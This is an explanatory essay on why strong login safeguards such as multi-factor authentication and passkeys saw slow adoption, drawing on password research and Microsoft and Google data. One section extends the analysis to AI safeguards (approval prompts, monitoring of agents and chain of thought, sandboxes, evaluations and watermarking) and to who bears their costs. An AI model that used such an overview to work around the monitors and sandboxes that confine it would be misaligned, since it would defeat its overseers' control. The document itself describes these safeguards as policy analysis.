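# Why effective safety mechanisms go unadopted, and what that predicts for AI safeguards

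## Logins, AI safeguards and how adoption is measured

A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent or limit harm from a system. Computer security has a long record of safeguards that worked well but that few people used. The best-documented cases concern logins, where people show an online service who they are. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now also have safeguards that they can adopt or neglect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from over 100 experts, cautions that effective technical safeguards do not ensure safety by themselves, because adoption varies across developers and settings.

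### Passwords and how they fail

Computers began to need passwords in the 1960s, when people started sharing them. MIT's Compatible Time-Sharing System was probably the first to use passwords, in 1961, according to *Passwords and the Evolution of Imperfect Authentication* (Bonneau, Herley and colleagues, 2015). They were meant to stop practical jokes and to keep researchers from using more than their share of computing time. Users soon guessed one another's passwords, and the master file leaked at least once. But everybody belonged to the same academic organisation, so administrators could resolve these problems, whereas the web had no such administrators. In the mid-1990s engineers tried to give web users cryptographic certificates instead, but managing certificates and keys on one's own computer proved too burdensome and no market developed. The password box on a web page became the standard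 without anyone formally specifying it.

Behind that box, a well-run service stores a hash instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that a computer can calculate from the password in a moment but cannot practically turn back. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the login rules of the US standards agency, also requires the service to mix in a salt, a random value that gives two people with the same password different hashes. At each login, the server repeats the calculation on what the visitor typed and compares the result with the stored hash. If they match, it sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that keeps the visitor logged in. The match shows only that the visitor knows the password, which an attacker can learn in three main ways.

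The simplest attack is guessing. An attacker who guesses on the live site must send every attempt to the server, which can limit the number of tries. Bonneau and colleagues calculate that, for a service whose million users each log in once a day, a billion guesses equal about three years of ordinary traffic. An attacker who has stolen the file of hashes can check a billion guesses on a single machine, with no server to limit the attempts. Long and complicated passwords help mainly against this offline guessing, and only if the site hashed and salted its file properly. Bonneau and colleagues cite estimates that over 40 per cent of sites stored passwords without hashing them.

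Password reuse makes each leak worse. A 2007 study found that the median user had 25 password-protected accounts but only six different passwords. Passwords stolen from a poorly secured hobby forum will therefore open some of its members' email and shopping accounts, however well those companies protect their own files.

In phishing, an attacker copies a login page and tricks the victim into typing their password there. A strong password doesn't help, because the victim gives it directly to the attacker.

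Whitehouse, David C and James L wrote in *Passkeys* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that most cyber harm to ordinary citizens comes from attackers using real credentials. For companies, though, the most common way in is through software flaws, which even a perfect login would not fix. Verizon found in its 2026 breach report that attackers used software flaws to get in in 31 per cent of confirmed breaches and stolen credentials in 13 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026).

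### Second factors and passkeys

Specialists sort proofs of identity into three factors: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a phone; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. An authenticator is the object or secret a person uses to prove their identity. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report* (2024) from Okta, which sells login software to employers, points out that one authenticator can supply two factors. For example, a registered phone can do so if it responds only after reading its owner's fingerprint.

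Multi-factor authentication (MFA), or two-step login, requires two or more kinds of proof of identity. In the familiar version, the user types a password and then a short code from a text message or an app. A guessed or leaked password is no longer enough to open the account, so a stolen list of passwords loses most of its value.

Phishing still works against one-time codes, however. The fake page adds a second box for the code, and the attacker enters the password and code on the real site before the code expires. NIST allows a code sent to a phone to remain valid for up to ten minutes. It accepts one-time codes as "something you have" but classes them as not phishing-resistant. A login method is phishing-resistant if even a deceived user cannot give its secret to a fake website. The NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026) calls all the traditional combinations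 of login factors, including those that use approvals tapped on a phone, "inherently phishable".

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. One stays secret on the user's device or in a synced account. The website holds the other and uses it to check that the device has the secret key, without ever receiving that key. The device will use a passkey only on the website it was made for, so a look-alike site gets nothing, as James L explains in a companion post, also titled *Passkeys*.

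Strong authentication is the general term for any login that requires more than a password or relies on something nobody can guess or phish.

### Five safeguards for AI systems

The AI measures that invite comparison with logins are a mixed group, and they differ in who pays for them and whom they protect.

Approval prompts are the AI safeguard most similar to a login step. An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions in software, such as running commands or using websites. When approval prompts are on, the agent waits for a person to agree before it takes certain actions. The prompts take that person's time and attention, and mostly protect their own files and accounts or their employer's. Bengio and colleagues discuss this arrangement as the "human in the loop" and caution that some decisions come too fast for a person to review and that people tend to trust automated systems more than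 they should.

Monitoring is automated or human review of an AI system's actions or reasoning to detect or stop harmful behaviour. A developer might run a second model over its customers' conversations, or over the chain of thought, the text that a model writes on the way to an answer. The developer pays for the extra computing and for the staff who read the alerts. Customers bear some of the burden through false positives, the harmless actions or requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks or flags. Bengio and colleagues mention AI safety research as one kind of useful work that enforcement can hinder. Much of the benefit goes to people who have no dealings with the developer, such as the intended victim of a fraud, although a company that monitors agents on its own network also protects itself.

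Access controls limit who may use an AI capability or what an agent may reach. A developer can vet customers before letting them use a risky capability, and close the accounts of those it catches committing crimes. Vetting loses the developer sales and takes up honest customers' time, and a few of those customers will be refused. It protects potential victims of misuse, most of whom will never be customers. A developer can also confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment from which the agent cannot, for instance, post to the internet. A sandbox protects whoever owns the surrounding systems, but an agent that cannot act on the outside world cannot do some of the jobs people want from it.

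An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, usually run before release. Testers may check, for example, whether a new model can help with a cyberattack. The developer pays for the work, but the delay often hurts it more. Bengio and colleagues note that a firm holding back a model for further tests risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. The public gets most of the protection, though the developer also benefits when a test exposes a fault before customers do.

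Content marking labels text, images or sound as the product of AI. A watermark is a faint pattern that software can detect in the content itself, such as in an image's pixels or a text's word choices. Metadata is a record stored with the file. Marking works only if the company behind the generator builds it in and websites preserve and display the marks. It benefits viewers whom a fake might deceive and people whom a fake might depict. The person who generates the content gains little and may well prefer it unmarked. Both kinds of mark can be removed or forged.

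### Costs, and who bears them

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Four of the five AI safeguards have a large externality, and approval prompts are the partial exception. Bengio and colleagues conclude, as economists usually do, that companies may not have enough reason to invest in reducing harms to third parties.

Password reuse creates an externality for logins too, even though a customer who sets up a second login step is guarding their own account. A forum that stores passwords carelessly bears little of the loss when thieves try them on other sites. It also doesn't have much reason to clean up afterwards. Bonneau and colleagues observe that breached websites often do not make users reset their passwords, for fear of losing those users, and that sites are even less likely to require a reset when the leak happened somewhere else.

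Friction is any effort, time, money or loss of function that a safeguard imposes on those who must adopt it. Usability is how little effort, time, error and learning a safeguard demands of the person using it. Deployability is how cheaply and compatibly organisations can add it to their existing systems. Both terms are standard in research on logins, and a 2012 rating of 35 password replacements grouped its 25 benefits under usability, deployability and security.

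Some friction comes from transition costs, the one-time costs of replacing an existing system, as distinct from the costs of running the new one. For a website that changes its login, these include rewriting the software, teaching customers the new routine and helping those who have locked themselves out. They can prevent a website from adopting a new method even if it would always be cheaper to run. Passwords are already in place, so keeping them involves no transition cost, and Bonneau and colleagues add that they also have the lowest start-up and running costs per user. Hardware tokens, small devices that generate login codes, saw limited use outside companies, probably because they cost too much relative to the value of a free online account.

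Defaults and mandates are two ways to get people to use a safeguard despite friction. A default is the setting that applies unless someone changes it, so if a safeguard is on by default, people who do nothing will have it. A mandate is a company rule or law that requires people to use the safeguard.

### Five meanings of "adopted"

Claims about how far a safeguard has spread are hard to compare because "adopted" can mean at least five things: the service has offered the safeguard to a user, the user has enrolled (set it up), the user has used it at a given login, the user relies on it for most logins, or the service enforces it, so that no one can log in without it.

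A hypothetical online shop has 1,000 accounts, each of which logs in ten times a month. The shop offers a phone code as a second login step to all but 100 customers, whose old version of its app cannot display the screen. Of the other 900, 400 have switched the code on. The shop normally asks them for it only on a device it does not recognise. In one month, 100 of these accounts need a code at all ten logins: 20 are staff accounts, for which the shop requires it, and the owners of the other 80 chose that setting. Another 200 accounts need a code two or three times each, 500 times in total. The last 100 log in only on their usual devices, so they never need a code.

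| Sense of "adopted" | What the shop counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | Accounts that can switch the code on | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Enrolled | Accounts that have switched it on | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Used at a given login | Logins that involved a code | 1,500 of 10,000 (15%) |
| Main method | Accounts that needed a code at most logins | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Enforced | Accounts that cannot log in without a code | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |

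The shop could announce 90, 40 or 15 per cent adoption and be telling the truth each time.

In reports on its own customers, Okta deals with the same problem openly by separating customers who have bought a product that includes MFA, organisations that have configured it, users who have enrolled and users who have signed in with it. It then defines three rates of actual use, all measured over one month. Okta (2023) defines the organisation-level rate as the share of customer organisations with users who signed in with MFA at least once. The user-level rate is the share of users who did so, and the event-level rate is the share of successful sign-ins that involved an MFA challenge. If the invented shop were a customer, it would count in full towards the organisation-level rate, but its user-level rate would be 30 per cent and its event-level rate 15 per cent.

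Okta's published figures measure adoption by user. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025) keeps that definition but excludes regulated environments and recalculates earlier years to match, so figures from older editions may not be comparable with the newer series. Okta also warns that its count misses people who use only another provider's MFA, and that most of its users are employees, whose options are often limited by company policy. A rise in "user adoption" among them may reflect their employers' decisions.

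The best measure of protection depends on how the safeguard works. In the shop, the enrolment figure is a better guide than the 15 per cent, because a thief with a stolen password would normally be on an unfamiliar device and would face the code on all 400 enrolled accounts. With passkeys, the enrolment figure can overstate protection. The NCSC's *Leave passwords in the past*, its April 2026 announcement in favour of passkeys, cites Google data showing that just over half of active UK users have one registered, but a phisher can still ask for the old password if the account accepts it.

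The same ambiguity affects claims about AI safeguards. A developer that says it monitors its agents may mean that it has built a monitor, that the monitor covers some of the agents' work, or that no agent can run without the monitor.

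## A 2012 rating of 35 replacements for the password

Adoption figures show how far a safeguard has spread but don't explain what held it back. Bonneau, Herley and colleagues took up that question for logins in *The Quest to Replace Passwords* (2012), which rated 35 schemes that companies and academics had proposed over about two decades. The schemes included password managers, single sign-on (where one account opens many websites), picture passwords, printed sheets of codes, hardware tokens, phones and fingerprints.

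The four researchers called the password's continued dominance "a major embarrassment to security researchers". They thought part of the trouble was that each research community judged new schemes by its own criteria. Security experts paid less attention to ease of use, usability experts tended to be optimistic about security, and inventors played down their own schemes' weaknesses. Almost any proposal could look like an improvement when judged this way. The researchers wanted a single list of criteria, long enough to include the practical constraints that academic proposals usually ignored.

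### The 25 benefits

The list has 25 benefits that an ideal login would offer: eight for usability, six for deployability and eleven for security, which includes privacy. Stajano, one of the four, wrote in the Light Blue Touchpaper blog post *The quest to replace passwords* (2012) that researchers already understood the tension between usability and security fairly well. Deployability was the new category. The team rated whether each scheme fully, almost or did not offer each benefit.

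Six of the benefits best explain the result. A scheme has Nothing-to-Carry if it requires no extra physical object. A scheme that needs a phone is rated "almost", since people carry phones anyway. A scheme is Efficient-to-Use if each login is acceptably quick. It has Easy-Recovery-from-Loss if people who forget the secret or lose the device can log in again soon, without much trouble, and can be sure of getting back in.

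Negligible-Cost-per-User covers what both the user and the website spend on devices, equipment and software. A scheme meets it if a startup that earns nothing from its users could plausibly afford the scheme. Server-Compatible means that a website can keep its existing password system unchanged.

Resilient-to-Phishing means that a fake website cannot collect credentials for later use on the real one. One-time codes meet this definition because it does not cover attackers who relay a code immediately, but they do not meet NIST's definition of phishing-resistant.

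The team rated designs, so they assumed that websites hash and salt their password files properly, though they knew that many do not. But they expected users to reuse passwords and choose weak ones. A scheme got full credit where a problem could not arise. A password, for example, was rated resilient to theft because there is no object to steal.

One member of the team studied and rated each scheme, and the others reviewed every score. They also compared the scores for each benefit across all the schemes to check that they had applied the same standard, and often sharpened a definition as a result. These checks make the ratings consistent, but they remain expert judgements. Bonneau and colleagues' full-length technical report explains the ratings of all 35 schemes. In it, the team acknowledge that they had seen no user studies of one token, the YubiKey, when they judged how quick it was to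 use. They also disclose that they had helped to design four of the schemes, and invite readers to check those ratings for bias.

### No scheme beats the password on everything

Passwords received full marks on all six deployability benefits. They also did well on usability, except that people have to remember and type them. They did badly on security, earning no credit for resisting guessing, phishing, malware or leaks from other websites.

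Every alternative did worse than passwords on deployability. Firefox's password manager came close because it fills in ordinary passwords on ordinary websites, but it lost a point for requiring a particular browser. The CAP reader, a calculator-like device that reads a bank card and displays a code to type in, achieved all eleven security benefits. But it is an extra object to carry, costs money, requires changes at the bank's end and shuts out blind customers, who cannot read its display. Its perfect security score also came with a warning that other researchers had already found serious flaws in the system.

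No scheme achieved all the usability benefits either. The stronger ones mostly fell short on Nothing-to-Carry, Efficient-to-Use and Easy-Recovery-from-Loss, where passwords do best. None of the hardware tokens or paper code sheets achieved more than one of those three. Schemes that relied on memory or pictures were easier to deploy but added little security. With fingerprints and other biometrics, people don't have to remember anything, but they can't replace a fingerprint that someone has copied.

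One scheme dominates another if it is better on at least one benefit and no worse on any. None of the 35 schemes dominates the password. Bonneau and colleagues call this a "Pareto equilibrium", from the economics term for a situation in which nobody can gain on one count without losing on another. Anyone who switches from passwords to a token gives up some benefits to get others, so whether switching is worthwhile depends on how much they value each. A token may well be the better choice for an account that needs strong protection, but the argument is weaker for a shopping account and hardly applies to most of the accounts people open.

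This explains why the choice is open, but not why so many websites made the same one. The team suggests that they did so because small gains often fail to supply the "activation energy" needed to overcome transition costs. In chemistry, activation energy is the energy a reaction needs to start, even if it will then release more than that.

*A Research Agenda Acknowledging the Persistence of Passwords* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2012) explains why the push is so hard to supply. The first website to change its login bears the full transition costs, and its competitors learn from its mistakes without sharing those costs, so moving last can be a real advantage. Facebook reached almost a million users before it took any funding, and a startup that hopes to grow like that often has no money to spend on each new user's login. No single party can impose a replacement on the web, and several parties,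 including users, can block one.

The activation-energy argument is plausible, but the ratings do not test it. Server-Compatible captures part of the work a website must do to switch, and Browser-Compatible captures part of the work of changing users' software. The list omits the effort of moving a person's existing accounts to a new scheme, as the team point out.

They also noticed an exception to the password's dominance. An organisation can always force people to use a less convenient login, but this is more common where it has a "de facto monopoly", as an employer has over staff accounts or a government over its own websites. Employees who dislike a login token cannot take their payroll account elsewhere. Large websites that compete for visitors can lose them, and the team saw little willingness among such sites to risk bad usability. On this account, whether a strong but awkward safeguard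 spreads often depends on how easily its users can leave.

### Passwords against a SecurID token

Bonneau and colleagues declined to give the schemes total scores, but they did provide a formula for readers who want them. The reader chooses a weight *W* for each benefit, according to its importance, and gives the scheme a rating *b* between 0 and 1. The score *S* is the sum of each weight times its rating:

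*S* = *W*₁*b*₁ + *W*₂*b*₂ + … + *W*₂₅*b*₂₅

The weights must be the same for every scheme in a comparison, but they can differ between settings, such as banking and gaming.

RSA SecurID, for years the leading hardware token, is a good system to compare with the password. It is a small device that displays a new six-digit code every 60 seconds. To log in, the user types a four-digit PIN followed by the current code. The table below converts the team's verbal ratings into numbers, counting "offers" as 1, "almost" as 0.5 and "does not offer" as 0. The 0.5 is an assumption, because the team never assigned a number to "almost".

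| Benefit | Meaning | Password | SecurID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorywise-Effortless | No secret to remember | 0 | 0 |
| Scalable-for-Users | No added burden from more accounts | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing-to-Carry | No extra object | 1 | 0 |
| Physically-Effortless | No more than a button press | 0 | 0 |
| Easy-to-Learn | Simple to work out and recall | 1 | 1 |
| Efficient-to-Use | Quick to log in | 1 | 0.5 |
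| Infrequent-Errors | Honest users usually succeed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Easy-Recovery-from-Loss | Convenient to regain access | 1 | 0 |
| **Usability** | | **4.5** | **2** |
| Accessible | No barrier to disabled people who can use passwords | 1 | 0 |
| Negligible-Cost-per-User | Affordable without revenue | 1 | 0 |
| Server-Compatible | No change to the site's login system | 1 | 0 |
| Browser-Compatible | No change to the user's software | 1 | 1 |
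| Mature | Proven in large-scale use | 1 | 1 |
| Non-Proprietary | Open to all without royalties | 1 | 0 |
| **Deployability** | | **6** | **2** |
| Resilient-to-Physical-Observation | Safe from onlookers and cameras | 0 | 1 |
| Resilient-to-Targeted-Impersonation | Safe from people who know the user | 0.5 | 1 |
| Resilient-to-Throttled-Guessing | Safe from guessing at a limited rate | 0 | 1 |
| Resilient-to-Unthrottled-Guessing | Safe from guessing at any speed | 0 | 1 |
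| Resilient-to-Internal-Observation | Safe from malware and eavesdropping | 0 | 1 |
| Resilient-to-Leaks-from-Other-Verifiers | Safe from leaks at other sites | 0 | 1 |
| Resilient-to-Phishing | Nothing a fake site can use later | 0 | 1 |
| Resilient-to-Theft | Useless to a thief | 1 | 1 |
| No-Trusted-Third-Party | No outside party to rely on | 1 | 0 |
| Requiring-Explicit-Consent | No login without the user's consent | 1 | 1 |
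| Unlinkable | No tracking between sites | 1 | 1 |
| **Security** | | **4.5** | **10** |
| **Total** | | **15** | **14** |

SecurID falls one point short on security because RSA keeps a copy of each token's secret number. In March 2011, attackers broke into RSA's database of these numbers. Until customers got replacement tokens, only the PIN protected their accounts.

With every weight at 1, the password wins by 15 to 14. Raising the weights of the eleven security benefits by only about 18 per cent produces a tie, and doubling them puts the token ahead by 24 to 19.5. Doubling the six deployability weights instead puts the password ahead by 21 to 16.

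Equal weights also favour some categories over others. Eleven of the 25 benefits concern security, so that category supplies 44 per cent of the available points and deployability only 24 per cent. If each category counted for a third of the score, the password would get 66 per cent and the token 50. Some ratings are also open to dispute. Under a stricter definition of phishing, the token would lose a point, but with the security weights doubled it would still beat the password by 22 to 19.5.

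Bonneau and colleagues warn that ranking schemes by the number of benefits they offer would be "simple-minded", and their own ratings show why. If every benefit counts equally, Firefox's password manager gets 16.5 points, more than the password itself. Pico, a login device that Stajano had designed but nobody had yet built, gets 15.5, even though it scores only 1 out of 6 for deployability.

A sum also lets many small advantages outweigh one disastrous fault. In a scheme by the computer scientist Daphna Weinshall, users memorise thirty pictures and trace a path through a grid of eighty, eleven times per login. In trials, each login took about three minutes. The raters considered adding a "fatal" rating for such cases, but for many benefits they could not decide how bad a failure had to be to count as fatal. They also worried that finer scores would give a false impression of precision.

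The 2012 rating found that no scheme kept every benefit that passwords already had, so people would lose something by switching to any of them. *SoK* (2024), a survey of web logins, wrongly summarises the result as showing that no scheme met as many criteria as passwords. The totals for Firefox and Pico contradict that summary.

### What happens when a site adds a second step

Most websites that strengthened their logins kept the password and added a second scheme. Bonneau and colleagues propose counting a usability or deployability benefit for the pair only if both schemes have it, but a security benefit if either does. This is because the user has to complete both steps and the website has to run both, while an attacker has to defeat both.

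The rule can be tested with the team's ratings of passwords, codes sent by text message, and Google's two-step login, introduced in 2011. The third column of figures below shows the lower of the password and text-message ratings for each usability and deployability benefit, and the higher for each security benefit.

| Category | Password | Text-message code | Both, by the rule | Google's two-step login, as rated |
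|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (of 8) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Deployability (of 6) | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Security (of 11) | 4.5 | 9 | 10.5 | 9 |

The rule comes close to the scores for Google's system, and the differences have clear causes. Google let people mark a browser as trusted, and then asked for a code there only every 30 days. This made logging in quicker, which added half a usability point. It also took away one and a half security points, because someone with access to a trusted browser needs only the password, and malware can steal the cookie that identifies the browser. The system scored one deployability point lower because it was unclear whether others could freely copy it.

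Under this rule, a two-step login can at best equal the password on each usability and deployability benefit, and it does worse wherever the second step falls short. The only possible exception the team mention is Scalable-for-Users, which they did not grant to Google because its users still had to remember a password. Security is therefore the only benefit a two-step login offers in return for the extra trouble, so people who don't expect anyone to attack their account have little reason to switch it on. Herley and van Oorschot report, without giving figures, that when PayPal and the games company Blizzard gave customers a choice, uptake of alternatives to the password was negligible.

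Even the security gain may be smaller than the rule implies. Bonneau and colleagues call the rule optimistic and cite an experiment by Wimberly and Liebrock, who found that people chose much weaker passwords when they knew a second factor was also protecting the account. The two steps may also fail together, since some malware had already spread from infected computers to phones plugged in for a software update.

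### Is the list unfair to newcomers?

The password may win on deployability because the criteria were based on it, and the team concede much of this objection. They say that they defined the first four deployability benefits by what passwords achieve. A new scheme can hardly be Server-Compatible, for instance, unless it works like a password. The other two benefits, Mature and Non-Proprietary, they say come naturally to a method with a long history.

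The objection does affect the totals. Without the first four deployability benefits, SecurID beats the password by 13 to 11. But people would still lose something by switching to tokens, which do worse than passwords on carrying and recovery, and neither of those benefits refers to passwords.

There is also a good reason to keep the biased criteria. Bonneau and colleagues reply that the "uneven playing field" reflects how a decentralised system like the internet works. Replacing a working password system costs a website the same whether or not the password deserved its head start. The deployability score is best understood as a measure of how hard it is to switch from passwords, and it is of little use for choosing a login when starting from nothing.

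These ratings can therefore go out of date even if the schemes don't change. If browser makers build in support for a new login scheme, that scheme becomes Browser-Compatible for every website at once.

### What later studies found

Researchers have since used the framework to rate many other login schemes, and some have changed it. *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017) adds benefits such as No-False-Rejects and Easy-to-Change-Credentials. In *Keep on rating*, Zimmermann, Gerber and colleagues set out to update the collection of ratings and discuss the framework's limits. Anyone who wants to rate AI safeguards this way will also have to change the list of benefits, since many of them make sense only for logins.

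*Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Web Single Sign-On Systems* (Alaca and van Oorschot, 2018) added 14 benefits for single sign-on and rated 14 systems. No system offered all the benefits or was best for every purpose. Single sign-on involves three parties (the user, the website and the company that vouches for the user), and they often want different things. OpenID Connect, a common standard, lets the vouching company give a user a different pseudonym on each website, so that the sites cannot link the accounts. Google, one of the largest such companies, did not implement this feature. Websites liked single sign-on because it made signing up easier and could give them access to customers' social circles. Mozilla Persona, which shared little data about users, attracted neither websites nor companies to vouch for users.

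Ease of recovery can take priority over security, as it did with Firefox's password manager. An early version of its synchronisation service protected people's stored passwords with a random key that existed only on their own devices. Many users had only one device and did not know to back up the key, so they lost their passwords when they replaced the device. Mozilla then switched to a key derived from a password that the user chooses. This made recovery easier, but it also meant that an attacker could try to guess the password.

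The successes in the same study fit the 2012 remark about monopolies fairly well. Alaca and van Oorschot cite SecureKey in Canada, which relied on large banks to vouch for millions of people, and BankID in Sweden and Norway. Large institutions had the resources to agree on a common system, and their customers already had bank logins.

The strongest alternative to the password so far has been a hardware key that works with FIDO2, an open login standard. In *Is FIDO2 the Kingslayer of User Authentication?* (2020), Lyastani, Schilling and colleagues rated a Yubico security key used without a password. The user plugs it in and presses a button. They found that it offered more of the 25 benefits than any existing alternative, and missed only Nothing-to-Carry, Easy-Recovery-from-Loss, Server-Compatible and Resilient-to-Theft. It was Browser-Compatible because all the major browsers had by then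 adopted the standard, at no cost to websites. They gave the key, priced at $20 to $27, an "almost" for negligible cost, which was more lenient than the 2012 rating, in which Bonneau and colleagues held that no token could have a negligible cost.

So the key still does not dominate the password, and people cared about the benefits it lacks. Lyastani and colleagues had 94 participants log in to mock websites, 46 with the key and 48 with a password. On a standard usability questionnaire, the key scored 82 out of 100 and the password scored 72. But when asked whether they would use the key themselves, 16 of the 46 key users said yes, 13 said yes with reservations, and 17 leaned against it or refused. In their written answers, 28 of the 46 mentioned losing the key or having it stolen. Most participants were in their twenties and the trial was short, so their answers are only a rough guide to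 what the public would do.

Recovery from loss has remained a weak point in newer designs. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) rates four types of passkey on the 25 benefits, using the 2012 password ratings as the baseline. *SSH-Passkeys* (2025), which adapts passkeys for logging in to remote computers, claims 6.5 of the eight usability benefits and identifies recovery as the largest remaining obstacle.

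## Two-step login offered as an option

Since the 2012 ratings, researchers at Microsoft and Google have measured the effect of a second login step on real accounts and found that it greatly improves security. Yet when Google and Twitter made the step optional, more than nine in ten accounts did not use it.

### How many attacks a second step stops

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) estimated in *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* that MFA lowers a business account's risk of compromise by 99.22 per cent. All six worked at Microsoft, and their data came from Azure Active Directory, the company's login service for organisations.

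Break-ins are hard to count because many victims change their password and tell nobody, and Microsoft cannot inspect billions of accounts by hand. So the team started with accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists read the logs for a sample of sessions from these accounts and decided whether an attacker had got in. They confirmed 15,195 compromised accounts without MFA and 1,525 with it.

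To estimate the totals for all accounts, the team used the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists use to count people who tend not to report themselves, such as drug users. If investigators know of 1,000 cases, and a separate random sample suggests that they know of one case in fifty, the true total is about 50,000. The Microsoft team put the share of compromised accounts that the specialists had caught at roughly 2.6 per cent with MFA and 0.2 per cent without. This gave totals of about 59,000 and 7.1 million, or 0.0079 per cent of all accounts with MFA and 1.0071 per cent of those without. The reduction in risk is then:

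1 − (0.0079 ÷ 1.0071) = 99.22 per cent

The result depends heavily on those two shares. There were only ten times as many confirmed cases without MFA as with it, and the multipliers raise that ratio to about 120 to 1. Meyer and colleagues do not report the size of the random sample or explain how they identified compromised accounts in it. MFA was also not assigned at random, and administrators who require it probably take other precautions too, which would make MFA look more effective than it is.

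The team also studied 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked. For 7,861 of them that had MFA, reviewers confirmed that an attacker had tried the stolen password. MFA stopped 98.56 per cent of these attacks. This is the share of attacks blocked. Meyer and colleagues call it a reduction in risk, but they had no comparison group without MFA. It is still strong evidence, because these attackers already had the right password. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66 per cent of cases, and Microsoft's authenticator app in just under 1 per cent.

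*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues at Google, 2019) reports how often each type of login challenge stopped different kinds of attacker, based on over 350,000 real hijacking attempts. Login challenges are extra checks that Google makes when a login looks suspicious, even if the user has never switched on two-step login. Many of them are the same checks that two-step login uses.

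| Check | Automated bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% | 100% | Too few cases |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Stating the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Stating the last login location | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |

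Bots mostly try leaked passwords in bulk and cannot read a victim's text messages. Phishers can ask for a phone number as easily as for a code. A prompt on the phone does better than a text message, possibly because it shows the device and location of the login attempt, so the user may notice something is wrong. The figures for targeted attacks come from only 453 challenges on 214 accounts. The 76 per cent figure for text messages has a margin of error of 6 points, and the 50 per cent figure for phone numbers has a margin of 20 points.

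These checks also stopped many honest users. When Google challenged a login from an unfamiliar device or network, 52 per cent of attempts failed in that session, although some were probably by hijackers. Within a week, 97.3 per cent of users had got in. In a separate experiment, Google challenged people on their usual devices, and only 45 per cent passed when it texted them a code. Of those who entered a code, 98 per cent got it right. Most of the others gave up or chose a different check, which was easy because the experiment offered a "Skip" button after five seconds.

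People who had switched on two-step login did much better. They logged in within the same session 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 89.5 per cent for people who needed only a password. But they had chosen the second step and expected it, so people who had not chosen it might find it harder.

### How many people switched it on

A 2015 study found two-step login on 6.39 per cent of the Gmail accounts it tested, according to Büttner and Gruschka's *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024). Google's own figure was under 10 per cent of active accounts about seven years after the company introduced the option, according to the slides for Google engineer Grzegorz Milka's talk *The Anatomy of Account-Takeover* (2018).

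Adoption was even lower on Twitter. In the second half of 2020, 2.3 per cent of active accounts had at least one second factor, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021), which cited the company's transparency report. X's *Account Security*, the current version of Twitter's page, gives 2.5 per cent for the first half of 2021 and 2.6 per cent for the second. The company called this growth "continued (albeit slow)". The page gives no later figures.

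Google could have required a second step but worried about losing users. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Milka asked "how many people would we drive out" if Google forced them to use more security. The 2012 raters similarly remarked that large sites competing for visitors rarely risk making logins harder.

Recent figures are much higher, but they aren't comparable with the earlier ones because they count people, who may use a second step on one account and not on twenty others. In its survey for 2025, the German industry association Bitkom (2026) found that 50 per cent of respondents used two-factor login. Yubico's *2025 Global State of Authentication Report* (2025), from a maker of security keys, found that almost a third of respondents used no MFA outside work. Some respondents who used a second step also had no choice, because a bank or another service required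 it.

In January 2023, Büttner and Gruschka asked 94 Google users to check their account settings, and 68 per cent reported having a second factor. Google had by then begun to enrol people automatically, so the rise from under 10 per cent is weak evidence of how many would have chosen it. None of these newer figures isolates voluntary uptake, and the best evidence on that is still the older data from Google and Twitter.

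### Websites that offered no second step

Many websites did not offer two-step login at all. Gavazzi, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Multi-Factor and Risk-Based Authentication Availability*, opened accounts on 208 of the 5,000 most popular sites and searched the settings by hand. They found that 88 sites (42.31 per cent) offered some form of multi-factor authentication. The share was 90.48 per cent among the sites they tested in the top 50 and 70 per cent among those in the top 100. No general news, sports or fashion site offered it, while over three-quarters of games sites and social networks did. The sample excluded online banking and mobile apps.

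The team also tested whether sites would notice a suspicious login. They logged in to each account ten times from Boston, and later used the correct password from a different computer that appeared to be in Bulgaria. Two months later they tried again, this time appearing to be in New Zealand. On that attempt, 46 sites blocked the login or asked for more proof, 23 only alerted the user, and 139 did nothing visible. Of the 208 sites, 105 had no MFA and did not react to the login.

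Users could get MFA on many sites that don't offer it themselves by logging in through another company's account. If they used this single sign-on wherever a site supported it, MFA would be available on 80.29 per cent of the sites, mostly through Google and Facebook. Those two companies also track people across the web, so users would give up some privacy for the added security.

Gavazzi and colleagues asked the sites that had not blocked the login why they lacked checks for suspicious logins. Only four gave a reason for not wanting them. Two thought their other defences were enough, one saw little demand from users, and one left logins to another company. None mentioned cost or technical difficulty. Four answers are very few, and they concern these checks rather than MFA, but they suggest a circle in which users ignore the option and sites see no reason to build it.

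### Why people declined

Setting up a second step takes effort before it provides any benefit. The user has to find the setting and then register a phone number, install an app or buy a key. The *Cybersicherheitsmonitor 2024*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency (BSI), found that the two most common reasons for not using protective measures in general were feeling overwhelmed and feeling safe already.

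People also fear losing access to their own accounts. Doerfler and colleagues cite a 2018 study of security keys whose participants had this as their main concern and saw no need for the extra protection. The fear is reasonable. In *Don't punish all of us*, Dutson, Allen and colleagues surveyed 4,275 students and staff at Brigham Young University a year after it adopted a two-step system called Duo. Most found Duo easy to use and felt safer with it, but about half said it had locked them out of their university account at least once.

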